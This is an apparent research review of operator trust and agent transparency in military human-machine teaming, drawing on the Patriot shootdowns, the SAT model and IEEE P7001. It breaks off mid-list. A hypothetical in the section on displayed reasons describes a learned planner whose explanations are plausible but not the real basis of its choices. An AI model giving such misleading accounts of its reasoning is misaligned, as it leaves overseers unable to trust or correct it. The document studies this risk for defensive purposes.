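# Operator trust and transparency in human-machine teaming with autonomous agents: definitions, requirements and measurement

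## Why operators of autonomous agents rely on them too much or too little

Human-machine teaming is work in which people and autonomous agents depend on each other to reach a shared goal. An autonomous agent, such as an uncrewed aircraft that plans its own search pattern, is a software or robotic system that perceives its surroundings, chooses actions towards a goal and works for some time without human input. The operator is the person who supervises, directs or works beside the agent and can accept, reject or override what it does. Operators often have no time to check the agent's work, so it matters a good deal whether they judge correctly when to believe it. Defence researchers study this problem in terms of trust and transparency, meaning the operator's awareness of what the agent is doing and why. The problem predates the current generation of agents. One closely studied case is an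 air-defence system that the US Army first fielded in 1984.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot combines a radar, a control station and missile launchers, and defends against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if a person authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had studied the system since the late 1970s, traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, in far more crowded airspace, and Hawley considered its firing logic "brittle" there, meaning that it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first guidance was to leave automatic mode off. The Army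 began using it in the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraqi ballistic missiles came in too fast for a person to work through each engagement, and came out of the war confident in the system.

On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent an electronic identification query, got no reply, and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and hit a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members.

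The British board of inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), lists many contributing causes. Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered weapons from all over the world and were loose enough to fit a descending Tornado. The aircraft's identification equipment had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The Patriot battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew saw little of the wider air picture. The Army had trained the Patriot crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited.

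After this, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had units leave Patriot in automatic mode but keep the launchers on standby. On 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. The batteries under him were in automatic mode, which he either did not know or had forgotten, so the first available launcher fired. The missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

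Accounts of Patriot's error differ. Konaev, Huang and Chahal (2021) write in *Trusted Partners* that the system misclassified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. In Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference produced a track where there was no missile, and the interceptor's own seeker, which it deploys as it nears the target, detected the jet instead.

The Tornado accident was roughly a case of too much trust, because the crew believed a wrong label. The second accident is harder to classify. The tactical director was working under an arrangement meant to restrain the machine, and he lost track of what state the machine was in. An Army board concluded that he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight and recommended a reprimand, but Hawley calls that judgment hindsight.

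Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts eleven engagements by US Patriot units in the campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, so 18 per cent of the engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, compares the nine missiles with some 41,000 coalition sorties. Measured against those sorties, Patriot units shot at about one friendly flight in 20,000. Both figures are correct. Friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare error on friendly flights produces a large share of the alarms. A crew looking at an alarm needs the first figure, but if it has watched thousands of aircraft pass without incident, its experience is much closer to the second.

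The board also judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened defended areas, and the board counted eight of those engagements as certain hits and the ninth as probable. The crews therefore had reason to trust the system, but they had no good way of telling when they should not.

### In, on and out of the loop

Hawley defines automation as the use of machines or electronics to control a system and to do the observing, information processing, deciding or work that people would otherwise do. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017) uses "automation" only for rule-based systems with pre-defined outcomes, such as a programmable thermostat, and "autonomous" for systems that can learn, direct their own behaviour and act in ways nobody can directly predict. By that distinction Patriot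 is automated, although in automatic mode it perceives, chooses and acts without human input. Konaev and colleagues point out that much of the research on trust concerns such older systems. They are unsure whether operators will defer more to machine-learning systems because these are more sophisticated, or be put off by their opacity.

What the operator has to do depends on how much the machine does alone. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) distinguishes three arrangements:

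- With a human in the loop, the system recommends and a person must approve or reject. Patriot in semi-automatic mode works this way.
- With a human on the loop, the system acts and a person watches, stepping in when something looks wrong. This is Patriot in automatic mode.
- With the human out of the loop, the system acts with no oversight.

A single system may switch between all three during one mission. The F/A-18 shootdown shows what can happen when the operator does not realize which one is active.

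In supervisory control, the usual name for the on-the-loop job, the operator sets goals, reads status information from a computer, and intervenes when necessary. But in Hawley's experience, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, because the operator has the authority to intervene but no basis for doing so. The Army later added a setting called Weapon Safe, which puts operators back in the loop by requiring their explicit consent to each engagement (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Giving consent takes time, which operators may not have against a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

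### Why a supervisor loses track

Air forces would like one operator to supervise several uncrewed vehicles. Suppose an operator has four aircraft, and one changes its plan while she is steering another around bad weather. When she turns back to it, she has to use the display to catch up on what it has been doing before she can judge whether the new plan makes sense. Each additional vehicle lengthens the time that the others go unwatched. The vehicles also differ in what they can do, and her orders change as the mission does. According to Bhaskara, this load on attention tends to make operators lose awareness of the situation, rely too heavily on the automation, or let their own skills decay.

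People are also poor at watching closely for hours while nothing happens. Major General Michael Vane, who asked Hawley's laboratory to study the Patriot shootdowns, described the supervisor's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley writes that when something does happen, an operator who has been out of active control is slower to notice it and to take the right action.

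Such an operator lacks what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. In 1995 Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. In her example, a military pilot reaches the first level by noticing three enemy aircraft and their positions and speeds, the second by understanding what the aircraft's location and closeness to one another indicate about their objectives, and the third by judging from their behaviour how likely they are to attack. Each level depends on the one before it, but a pilot can reach the first without the others.

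Endsley's levels also apply when part of the situation is a machine. The tactical director on 2 April perceived a missile track. He did not comprehend that automatic mode and ready launchers together permitted the system to fire, so he could not project the effect of his order. The SAT model, a scheme for deciding what an agent should display, builds on Endsley's levels for this reason.

### Misuse and disuse

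In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley gave the two errors of reliance their usual names: misuse, which is relying on an automated system when one should not, and disuse, which is failing to rely on it when one should.

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 are a standard example of misuse, and Hawley applies the term to them. He does not put most of the blame on the crews. Operational tests had already shown that the software misclassified tracks, but Hawley's 2007 report records that this knowledge never reached operator training or tactics. Crews learned to trust the system "without question" from an organisation that had reason to know better. Hawley is not a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, but the British board had criticised the crew's training before his team reported. *Machine Failing* (2024) connects the shootdowns, along with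 the 2017 collision of the USS John McCain, to flaws in how the services acquire and develop software. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's handling of Patriot with the Navy's handling of its Aegis combat system and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways.

Experienced people also rely on automation too much, so bad training cannot be the whole explanation. Konaev and colleagues describe a flight-simulator experiment with 25 pilots. When an automated warning signalled an engine fire, all 25 shut the engine down, even though every other indicator was normal. The pilots also missed 55 per cent of the faults that the automation did not flag. The more experienced pilots were less likely to catch the automation's failures, perhaps because they had learned from years of using reliable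 equipment not to look.

A possible example of disuse comes from the same war. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, withdrew their authority to fire even in self-defence. Every shot now needed specific Air Force approval, and ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for that. Hawley writes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight", just after the system had dealt with nine out of nine missiles. He does not call this disuse, and the order is easy to defend, because Patriot might have shot down another friendly aircraft and Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot would have had to stop. If Iraq had fired one, the order might be judged differently. Disuse is generally harder to assess than misuse, because misuse causes accidents that can be investigated, while an unused capability usually leaves no record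 of what it would have done.

The swing from relying on an agent too much to relying on it too little fits a pattern in the research that Konaev and colleagues review. People often expect a great deal of an intelligent system at first, then lose more trust in it than its record warrants after it makes a mistake. Complexity can also lower trust. Bhaskara notes that operators who cannot work out why an agent made a choice begin to question its accuracy, whether or not the choice was sound.

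### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Researchers distinguish trustworthiness, trust and reliance, all of which people may call "trust" in everyday speech. For example, an uncrewed ground vehicle proposes a route through a town to its operator. Its routes are passable nine times in ten on clear days and six times in ten in fog. That record is part of the vehicle's trustworthiness, a property of the system that does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. Trust is an attitude, in this case the operator's confidence that the vehicle will get her supplies through when she cannot be sure it will and stands to lose them. Reliance is behaviour, such as pressing "accept" on the proposed route.

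Any of these can change without the others. If fog makes the vehicle less trustworthy but the operator does not know how fog affects it, her trust stays the same, and researchers call it poorly calibrated. She may also accept a route she distrusts because she has thirty seconds to decide and no alternative. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado may have been in a similar position. They relied on the machine's label, but they also had a minute to decide, a doctrine of firing early and rules of engagement that permitted the shot, so we cannot tell from their decision to fire how much they believed the label.

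The US guidebook similarly distinguishes trust, a human feature that varies from person to person, from trustworthiness, a system feature that testers can measure more objectively. An engineer can make an agent more trustworthy without changing how much operators trust it. Operators need a way to see how much trust the agent deserves in each case.

### What transparency is supposed to do

One proposal is to show operators the agent's plans and reasons, on the hypothesis that they will then rely on the agent when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. But a display that simply makes the agent more persuasive will lead operators to accept more of its bad advice as well as more of its good advice, and a researcher who counts only the good advice will see an improvement. To test the hypothesis, researchers therefore need an agent that is sometimes wrong, and they need to count separately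 what operators do when it is wrong.

The Patriot cases suggest why transparency appeals and where it might fail. If the display on 22 March had shown the crew that the label rested on a loose flight profile and a missing identification reply, they might have waited, and that would probably have been enough. But they would have had to read and weigh this information within a minute, at night, while believing that a missile was coming at them. On 2 April, a plain warning that ready launchers would fire at once might have stopped the order. Explaining the alarm itself would have helped less if Hawley's account of the radar interference is right, because the display would have given the tactical director good reasons to believe in a missile that was not there.

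## What transparency means and what an agent must show

### Awareness and display

Researchers use "transparency" both for what an operator knows about an agent and for what the agent's display shows. Bhaskara, who reviewed the early experiments for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, defines transparency as an operator's awareness of the agent's actions, decisions, behaviour and intention. But Bhaskara also calls a system transparent when it communicates this information through an interface. In the review's discussion of the experiments, the level of transparency rises with the amount of information on the screen.

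What an operator knows about an agent can easily differ from what the display shows. An operator may ignore a detailed display, and one who has worked with the same agent for years may know what it is doing from a simple map.

The definition of transparency also affects how informative some common claims are. If transparency means awareness of the agent, then "transparency improves situation awareness" is close to a tautology, because situation awareness includes awareness of any agent that is part of the situation. The claim still has a little content, since knowing what the agent is doing might help the operator understand everything else. But designers want to know whether a particular display makes operators more aware, and it may not. Testing this requires varying the display and measuring awareness separately. Only one of the five experiments in Bhaskara's review did so, and none tested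 whether operators had formed a more accurate idea of how the agent works.

Other definitions involve both what the system displays and what the operator understands. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a US Army Research Laboratory report, call transparency a "descriptive quality of an interface", meaning its ability to help an operator comprehend an agent's intent, performance, future plans and reasoning. Under this definition, transparency is a property of the interface, but measuring it requires finding out what operators comprehend. Lyons and Havig (2014), in *Transparency in a Human-Machine Context*, call transparency a method for establishing shared intent and shared awareness between a person and a machine.

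*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) defines transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system", a phrase Mica Endsley and two co-authors used in 2003. It divides transparency into display transparency and explainability. Display transparency gives the operator a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, such as a map that shows an aircraft turning. Explainability gives the operator information afterwards about the logic behind what the system did or recommended, such as a note on why the aircraft turned ten minutes ago.

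Verhagen (2026), in the Delft doctoral dissertation *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, distinguishes transparency from explainability without reference to time, defining transparency as disclosing information and explainability as clarifying it. For example, an aircraft that reports "Fuel 40 per cent" discloses information. Adding "Enough to reach the northern sector, but not to return against this wind" clarifies it, and an operator might want that clarification before the aircraft leaves.

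### Seeing into and seeing through

Human-factors researchers usually call a machine transparent when people can inspect its workings. Software engineers sometimes use the word in a roughly opposite sense, for a process that runs without the user being aware of it. That sense follows ordinary speech, in which people look through a transparent thing, such as a clean window, without noticing it.

Rajabiyazdi, in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, calls these two ideas "seeing-through" and "seeing-into". Seeing into automation means a designer discloses complexity the automation would otherwise hide. Seeing through it means the operator perceives the task itself, with the automation in the background. In a search at sea, a panel listing the planner's reasons lets the operator see into the planner. A chart showing the coastline, the fog and the water already searched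 lets her see through the planner to the search.

A designer may have to trade information about the system against information about the world, because a panel about the planner takes screen space and attention away from the chart. Some displays provide some of both. The National Academies committee cites Endsley and Christopher Wickens on the value of showing people which raw data a system has included in its assessment. An operator looking at those data learns about the world and may also notice what the system has left out.

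Most of the work on autonomous agents, including the schemes described below, is about seeing into them.

### Transparency that an inspector can test

A definition of transparency that depends on what operators comprehend is awkward for a buyer or regulator, because someone has to recruit operators and test them. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft standard from IEEE, an engineers' association that publishes technical standards, that avoids this problem. In the draft, transparency means that the system, or the people who designed it, give information to someone with a stake in what it does. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of the system's actions, and in a form meaningful to the recipient.

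The draft sets levels from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users of robots, the levels look like this:

- At level 1, users get a manual that sets out how the robot will behave in different circumstances.
- At level 2, the manual takes the form of an interactive visualisation or simulation.
- At level 3, the robot has a function that answers "why did you just do that?"
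- At level 4, it has a function that answers "what would you do if…?"

Nobody has yet defined level 5 for users. An assessor checks only whether the feature is demonstrably present, so two assessors should usually agree. But a robot can pass at level 3 even if nobody has measured whether its answers leave users better informed.

Investigators have a separate set of levels, which starts with a device that records the situation around an accident and rises to a log of the reasons for the robot's high-level decisions. Separate levels make sense for Patriot because a board of inquiry can use a complete record that takes weeks to replay, whereas the crew on 22 March needed something they could read in well under a minute. A higher level is not always worth having. Winfield and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital cleaning robot whose makers leave out the "why" function because the robot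 has few behaviours and can signal them with lights and sounds.

### Six kinds of information for a person and a robot

The draft standard leaves open what an explanation should contain. Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, written at the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research, offers a list. Earlier experimenters had each studied one kind of information, such as the reason for a robot's unexpected behaviour or the reliability of a decision aid. Lyons thought that operators of more autonomous systems would need a good deal more, and sorted it into six "models", meaning bodies of information that the person and the robot should share. Four of them are about the robot and its surroundings:

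- The intentional model covers why the robot exists and the broad principles on which it acts. If it can override a human order, the operator should know that it can, and when and why it would.
- The task model covers the robot's current goal, its progress, its errors, and how capable it is under present conditions.
- The analytical model covers how the robot reaches decisions. An operator who knows that it combines satellite images with ground sensors can take over the navigation when she hears that someone has compromised the sensors.
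- The environmental model covers the terrain, weather, threats and time limits that the robot has registered.

Lyons illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers over one spot for a long time. The hovering makes sense if the display shows that the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but if it shows that the robot is returning to base, the operator can infer that something is wrong. The two cases call for opposite responses, yet they would look the same on a video feed of the robot.

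The remaining two models include the operator. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for which task and how much autonomy the system currently has. The tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown lacked this information. The human state model covers the operator's workload, stress and fatigue, as far as the system can detect them. Lyons suggests that a robot might recommend taking on more of the work when its operator is overloaded, or even take control if her fatigue creates a danger. But a system that takes control from a tired operator changes the division of labour when she is least likely to notice, so the human state model is safe only when combined with a good teamwork model.

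Lyons does not expect all of this to fit on a screen, and suggests that operators can learn the intentional and analytical models in training. Lyons also advises caution about studies in which novices interact with a robot for a short session, because people might rely on the robot differently if they understood it deeply. Lyons and Havig add that irrelevant or excessive information can make an operator more uncertain.

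### The SAT model

A designer deciding what to put on a display needs something narrower than Lyons's list, such as the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model. Chen and colleagues built this model from three sources.

The first was Endsley's three-level account of situation awareness. They also drew on John Lee and Katrina See, who argued that people develop trust in automation from three factors: purpose, process and performance. Purpose is whether people are using the automation as its designer intended, process is whether its algorithm suits the task, and performance is its reliability, predictability and capability. For example, the operator of an uncrewed ground vehicle might know that its purpose is to find threats along a route, that its software identifies threats instead of only watching an area, and that it performs poorly on some terrain.

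Finally, they drew on a 1995 framework by Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff for building software agents from beliefs, desires and intentions. As technical terms, which don't imply a mind, beliefs are the agent's stored information about the world, desires are its possible goals, and intentions are the goals it has committed to. The software updates its beliefs from sensors and messages, selects a goal, and carries out a plan. An operator who can inspect the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions can tell whether a bad plan came from wrong information or from the wrong goal.

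The model has three levels.

**Level 1** covers what the agent is doing: its state, current goal, progress and proposed actions. Chen and colleagues describe a prototype interface that draws a vehicle's possible path as a dashed line on a map and makes the line solid once the operator confirms the plan.

**Level 2** covers why the agent is acting as it is. It includes the agent's reasoning, the constraints on its plan, and "affordances", which are features of the environment that help the agent, such as a clear line of sight. It can also include risks and trade-offs between alternatives.

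**Level 3** covers what the agent predicts, including the likely consequences of the plan, its chance of success, and the uncertainty in those predictions.

The levels resemble Endsley's, but they are separate types of information that do not build on one another, and an operator may not need all of them. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator with very little time might decide well enough from the proposed action and its predicted outcome, without the reasons. Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this.

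The levels also overlap. Chen and colleagues list an agent's history of past performance under both Level 2 and Level 3. In a later experiment with a simulated robot mule that carries supplies for an infantry squad, the Level 1 display included the strongest current influence on the robot's reasoning, which one would expect at Level 2.

Chen and colleagues write that "it is not expected that trust will increase with transparency", because an operator who learns more about an unreliable agent should trust it less.

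### Showing uncertainty

Uncertainty belongs to Level 3 because predictions depend on things the agent cannot know exactly, but it can also arise earlier. The National Academies committee describes a scheme by Endsley and Debra Jones in which uncertainty arises in the data (a sensor is missing or two sensors disagree), in the classification of what the data mean (the problem for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado), in the projection of future events, and in whether a chosen action will have the desired result.

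Designers must also decide how to show probabilities, which people read badly, especially near zero and one. Chen and colleagues point out that a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but the same change expressed as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1, looks like a fivefold improvement. They found the research on the best format "anything but clear", but they recommend ranges or graphics over bare numbers, and special training for operators who must interpret extreme values.

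They also recommend that military displays present the chance of success instead of the chance of failure. According to the psychology they cite, people tend to avoid risk when they see their options as gains and to seek it when they see them as losses. The recommended wording therefore pushes operators towards the safer plan. That may be desirable, but an operator who always sees the same wording has no way to notice its influence.

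### From a display to a conversation

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, extended the model so that information also flows from the operator to the agent. For example, an agent might plan around three constraints when the operator has an intelligence report showing that one no longer matters. The plan alone would look only slightly odd to her, but if the display includes the agent's reasoning, she can see the outdated constraint and tell the agent to ignore it.

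In the extended version, the three levels also form a loop. In an example from Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues, a vehicle has to visit a tree and then a sign. It meets an obstruction on the way to the tree, so its predictions change. On the way to the sign, it takes a new route to avoid that obstruction, gets stuck in a mud puddle, and has to change its goal to getting out. The plan, the reasons and the predictions all change during the trip, so a display that updates only one of them will mislead whoever reads it.

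The extended model takes from Lyons the idea that each side should also show its part in shared tasks. The robot mule already displays what it has registered about its squad's actions, so that a soldier can see when it has misread them. Most of the rest was still a proposal in 2018, when the team planned to build and test controls that would let people change the priority of the mule's constraints. In *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, Holder, Huang and colleagues take up the same idea from a practitioner's perspective and argue that teams work better the more people and agents understand one another's capabilities, limits, inputs and outputs.

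### A search for a missing boat

In a hypothetical search for a small missing boat, an operator has an uncrewed aircraft with a camera and an uncrewed surface vessel with a radar to cover two sectors. A planning agent recommends sending the aircraft north and the vessel south. The alternative is to swap them.

| Display | What the operator sees |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | The aircraft will search the northern sector and the vessel the southern one. The chart shows routes, positions and fuel. |
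| Level 2 | The current makes it 70 per cent likely that the boat is in the north. In clear air the camera finds a boat in its sector 90 per cent of the time and the radar 70 per cent, so the aircraft should take the likelier sector. |
| Level 3, prediction | The plan has an 84 per cent chance of finding the boat. Swapping the vehicles would give 76 per cent. |
| Level 3, uncertainty | These figures assume clear air. In fog the camera would succeed only 30 per cent of the time, while the radar would work as before. The forecast puts the chance of fog at 20 per cent, but it is six hours old. |

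With Level 1 alone, the operator can check that the plan fits her orders and notice if a vehicle strays, but she has little basis for preferring the swap. Level 2 shows her the reasoning behind the plan, which she can compare with what she knows. If a fishing crew has just reported the boat in the south, she can see that the plan depends on an estimate that is now wrong.

The predictions come from simple arithmetic. In clear air, the recommended plan finds the boat with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.84, and the swap gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.76. In fog, the recommended plan drops to 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while the swap drops only to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. If *p* is the chance of fog, the two plans are equally good when

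0.84 − 0.42*p* = 0.76 − 0.18*p*,

which gives *p* = 1/3. At the forecast's 20 per cent, the agent is right to recommend its plan. But suppose a coastal station has just radioed that fog is forming, and the operator now thinks fog is as likely as not. The recommended plan then has a 63 per cent chance of success and the swap 67 per cent, so she should reject the recommendation.

A display that gave the prediction without its uncertainty would have shown her 84 against 76 and made her more confident in a plan she had good reason to reject. Adding a level of transparency can therefore make a display worse if the designer includes only part of that level. She also would not do this algebra while a boat was missing. A better display would do it for her and show only that the swap is preferable if the chance of fog is above one in three. She could compare that with the radio call in a few seconds.

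### How experimenters built low and high transparency

The five experiments that Bhaskara reviews used displays of roughly this kind. Mercado and colleagues had participants choose between two plans for a group of uncrewed vehicles, and Stowers and colleagues used a similar task with a modified interface. Selkowitz and colleagues used the robot mule. In 2015, Wright and colleagues had people plan routes for soldiers on foot, and in 2016 they had people redirect a convoy on an agent's advice. Bhaskara relabelled all the conditions as low, medium, high and very high transparency, with each level adding information to the one below it.

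| Experiment | Low | Medium adds | High adds | Very high adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | The bare plan, such as a sector search for a friendly boat | Reasons: speed, coverage and vehicle capabilities, in text and a wheel-shaped chart | Uncertainty, such as the unknown effect of fog on speed | – |
| Stowers and colleagues | – | The plan with reasons for each option | Predicted success of each plan | What is uncertain, and what the agent assumes in its place |
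| Selkowitz and colleagues | Status, map, location and resources | An icon for the reason behind an action | Predicted use of resources | Half-opaque blocks and shaded areas for uncertain predictions and positions |
| Wright and colleagues, 2015 | Routes coloured by their cost in time or energy | Reasons, in text boxes and a bar graph | Effect of a route on resources for the whole mission | – |
| Wright and colleagues, 2016 | A recommendation to change route | The reason, such as dense fog | The age of the report, such as one hour | – |

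The "high" column covers three kinds of information. High transparency meant information about uncertainty for Mercado's participants, predictions for Stowers's and Selkowitz's participants and the 2015 route planners, and a time stamp in the convoy experiment. If high transparency helped in one experiment and had no effect in another, that alone does not show that the results disagree, because the participants saw different kinds of information.

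Researchers can describe even a single condition differently. Bhaskara treats Mercado's fullest display as adding uncertainty to reasons, while Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues describe it as adding predictions that include uncertainty. Stowers's team later separated predictions from uncertainty. They had no condition that showed only the plan, so their least transparent display corresponds to Mercado's middle one.

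Stacking the levels causes a further problem, because each step up changes the kind of information and increases the amount. In the convoy experiment, "Dense fog, one hour" could mean that the fog has probably cleared or that it has had an hour to thicken. If participants do worse with the time stamp, they may have too much to read or just one item they cannot interpret. A designer would respond to overload by removing information from the display, and to ambiguity by rewording a line.

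Researchers could separate the effects of the kind and amount of information by giving one group reasons, another group predictions of about the same length, and a third group both. The SAT model allows this design because its levels do not depend on one another. Rajabiyazdi faced the problem of separating kind from amount when trying to combine the results of 46 experiments, and grouped comparisons by whether the fuller display added one, two, or more than two types of information. This keeps the amount added roughly constant within each group, but it still counts a reliability figure and a reason as equivalent.

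### Explaining before a mission or during it

Operators have the least time to read explanations when a mission is going badly, which is also when they most need to know whether the agent is right. The National Academies committee reports a disagreement about how to address this. Miller argued in 2021 that people in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system as it works, so they should build their understanding in training, planning and briefings, or afterwards in debriefings. Endsley and a US Air Force report argued that real-time displays will matter more than before, because systems that learn will make operators' training out of date.

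The committee's own opinion falls in between. In fast-moving situations, it expects operators to decide from the real-time display and explanations mainly to improve their understanding for next time. When people have time to read explanations, it thinks the explanations may affect the decision directly. It asks for research on which information belongs in the display and which belongs in explanations.

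Separating facts that last from facts that change resolves much of the dispute. An operator can learn in a classroom that the aircraft's camera fails in fog, but not that tonight's forecast is six hours old. In the Tornado shootdown, the Patriot crew could have learned about the loose missile criteria in training, but only a display could have shown them how much weight to put on the missing identification reply.

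A problem remains with agents whose behaviour changes after training, because even facts about them that were expected to stay true can go out of date. An armed force could freeze an agent's software between briefings, but it would lose some of the benefit of having an agent that learns. If it lets the agent keep learning, operators will need some notice of what has changed, and they will have to read it while attending to everything else.

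### Whether the displayed reasons drove the choice

Level 2 information is useful only if the reasons on the screen are the ones that produced the plan. In most of the experiments this was never in doubt, because researchers scripted both the recommendation and the reasons. Mercado's agent sometimes recommended the wrong plan, but according to Bhaskara the information supporting its recommendations was always accurate. Participants who learned to believe the reasons were therefore right to do so, but an operator in the field might be wrong to believe them.

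Early expert systems also gave real reasons. MYCIN, a rule-based program, could explain a conclusion faithfully by printing the chain of rules it had applied. The National Academies committee notes that such traces were often unsatisfying, partly because they contained more than people wanted to know.

Machine-learned systems offer no such guarantee. Much of their recent improvement has come from methods that are hard for people to interpret and for machines to inspect, and the committee compares explaining them to explaining how to ride a bicycle. A designer can add a component that generates explanations, but these are interpretations of the agent's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues report that the working group behind the draft IEEE standard debated whether to require such interpretations at all, because they could introduce their own biases or errors.

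Suppose that in the boat search, a learned planner has learned to send the aircraft to whichever sector is nearer its base, because in the training data that was usually the likelier sector too. The display shows that the aircraft is going north because the boat is probably there. This is true tonight and sounds sensible, so the operator approves. After twenty such nights, she trusts the planner to account for currents, which it does not do. When the likelier sector is the far one, the explaining component may generate another plausible reason for choosing the near one. The operator would have been safer with no reasons, because she would have had to check the current herself.

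People do not seem to guard against this well. The National Academies committee cites studies in which even explanations with no meaningful new information increased people's trust. It adds that using the field's vocabulary makes an explanation seem more credible, whatever its content.

One of several replies is to build agents whose reasoning people can read, and to accept any resulting loss of performance. Rajabiyazdi did something like this in an experiment on maintaining hydraulic equipment, which used a learned model made of decision trees and limited their number and depth so that participants could follow it. Participants saw the model's decision rules, a graph of how much each feature contributed to its output, or both. A planner for several vehicles in a changing environment may be too complicated for this approach.

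Engineers can also test the reasons that a display gives for a plan. If the display lists the current as the reason, an engineer can reverse the current in the planner's input and run it again. If the plan stays the same, that is evidence that the current was not the reason. It is not conclusive, because a plan can have two sufficient reasons and stay the same without one of them, so the engineer has to vary several inputs in combination. This is work for a test range, and engineers can do it long before an operator sees the display.

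The objection also has little bearing on the other two levels. An operator can watch whether the aircraft flies the route it displayed. Over a season, her unit can count how often searches succeeded when the display predicted an 84 per cent chance of finding the boat. The unit will therefore find out if a learned agent's predictions are bad, but its records won't reveal a false reason given for a successful plan.

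## What trust means and when it is calibrated

*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Researchers who study trust in machines use this definition most often.

Lee and See separate this attitude from behaviour using a scheme from the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator believes that her supply vehicle has been getting through lately, feels fairly confident in it, intends to send it tonight, and does so unless something stops her. Her trust is her confidence in the vehicle. Lee and See think trust is partly a feeling, and that feelings influence people's reasoning about a machine more than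 reasoning influences their feelings. If so, a display of accurate figures might correct an operator's beliefs without changing her trust much.

Because the definition refers to goals, trust applies to a particular job. The operator may trust the vehicle to carry water but not casualties, and if she does not depend on it for anything, the question of trust does not arise.

Uncertainty matters because an operator who could inspect the whole route beforehand would not need to trust the vehicle. Lee and See argue that trust guides people when a machine is too complex to understand completely. Transparency might therefore replace some trust instead of adding to it.

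Vulnerability means that the operator stands to lose something. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues point out in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that researchers often overlook it. A student who loses a simulated truck loses very little, so it is debatable whether her rating of the truck measures trust in Lee and See's sense.

In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Lee and See describe this definition, which makes trust an intention, as the most widely accepted one. Suppose a commander is confident that the vehicle will get through nine times in ten, but will not send it with her unit's only supply of blood. She trusts it a good deal by Lee and See's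 definition, but does not trust it with this job by the 1995 definition.

Lee and See object to treating trust as an intention because workload, self-confidence and awareness of the situation also affect what people are willing to do. A researcher who counts willingness as trust cannot separate the effect of trust from the effects of these other factors.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See divide the grounds for trusting a machine into performance (what it has done), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The SAT model later borrowed these three categories. They correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, the grounds Mayer, Davis and Schoorman give for trusting people.

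Trust in other people often begins with what they do and only later becomes faith in their motives, but trust in machines can develop in the reverse order. Lee and See describe experiments by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which operators had read a description of what the automation was for and at first based their trust on that purpose, before the machine had much of a record. A soldier who gets a new vehicle, a manual and a contractor's briefing is in much the same position.

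An operator who has only one of these grounds can go wrong in a different way with each:

- With performance alone, she has seen twenty good runs in clear weather and has no reason to expect trouble in fog. When the vehicle fails, she cannot tell bad luck from a permanent limitation.
- With process alone, she knows that the vehicle steers by camera, so she expects trouble in fog before it happens. But she does not know that the camera on this particular vehicle is loose.
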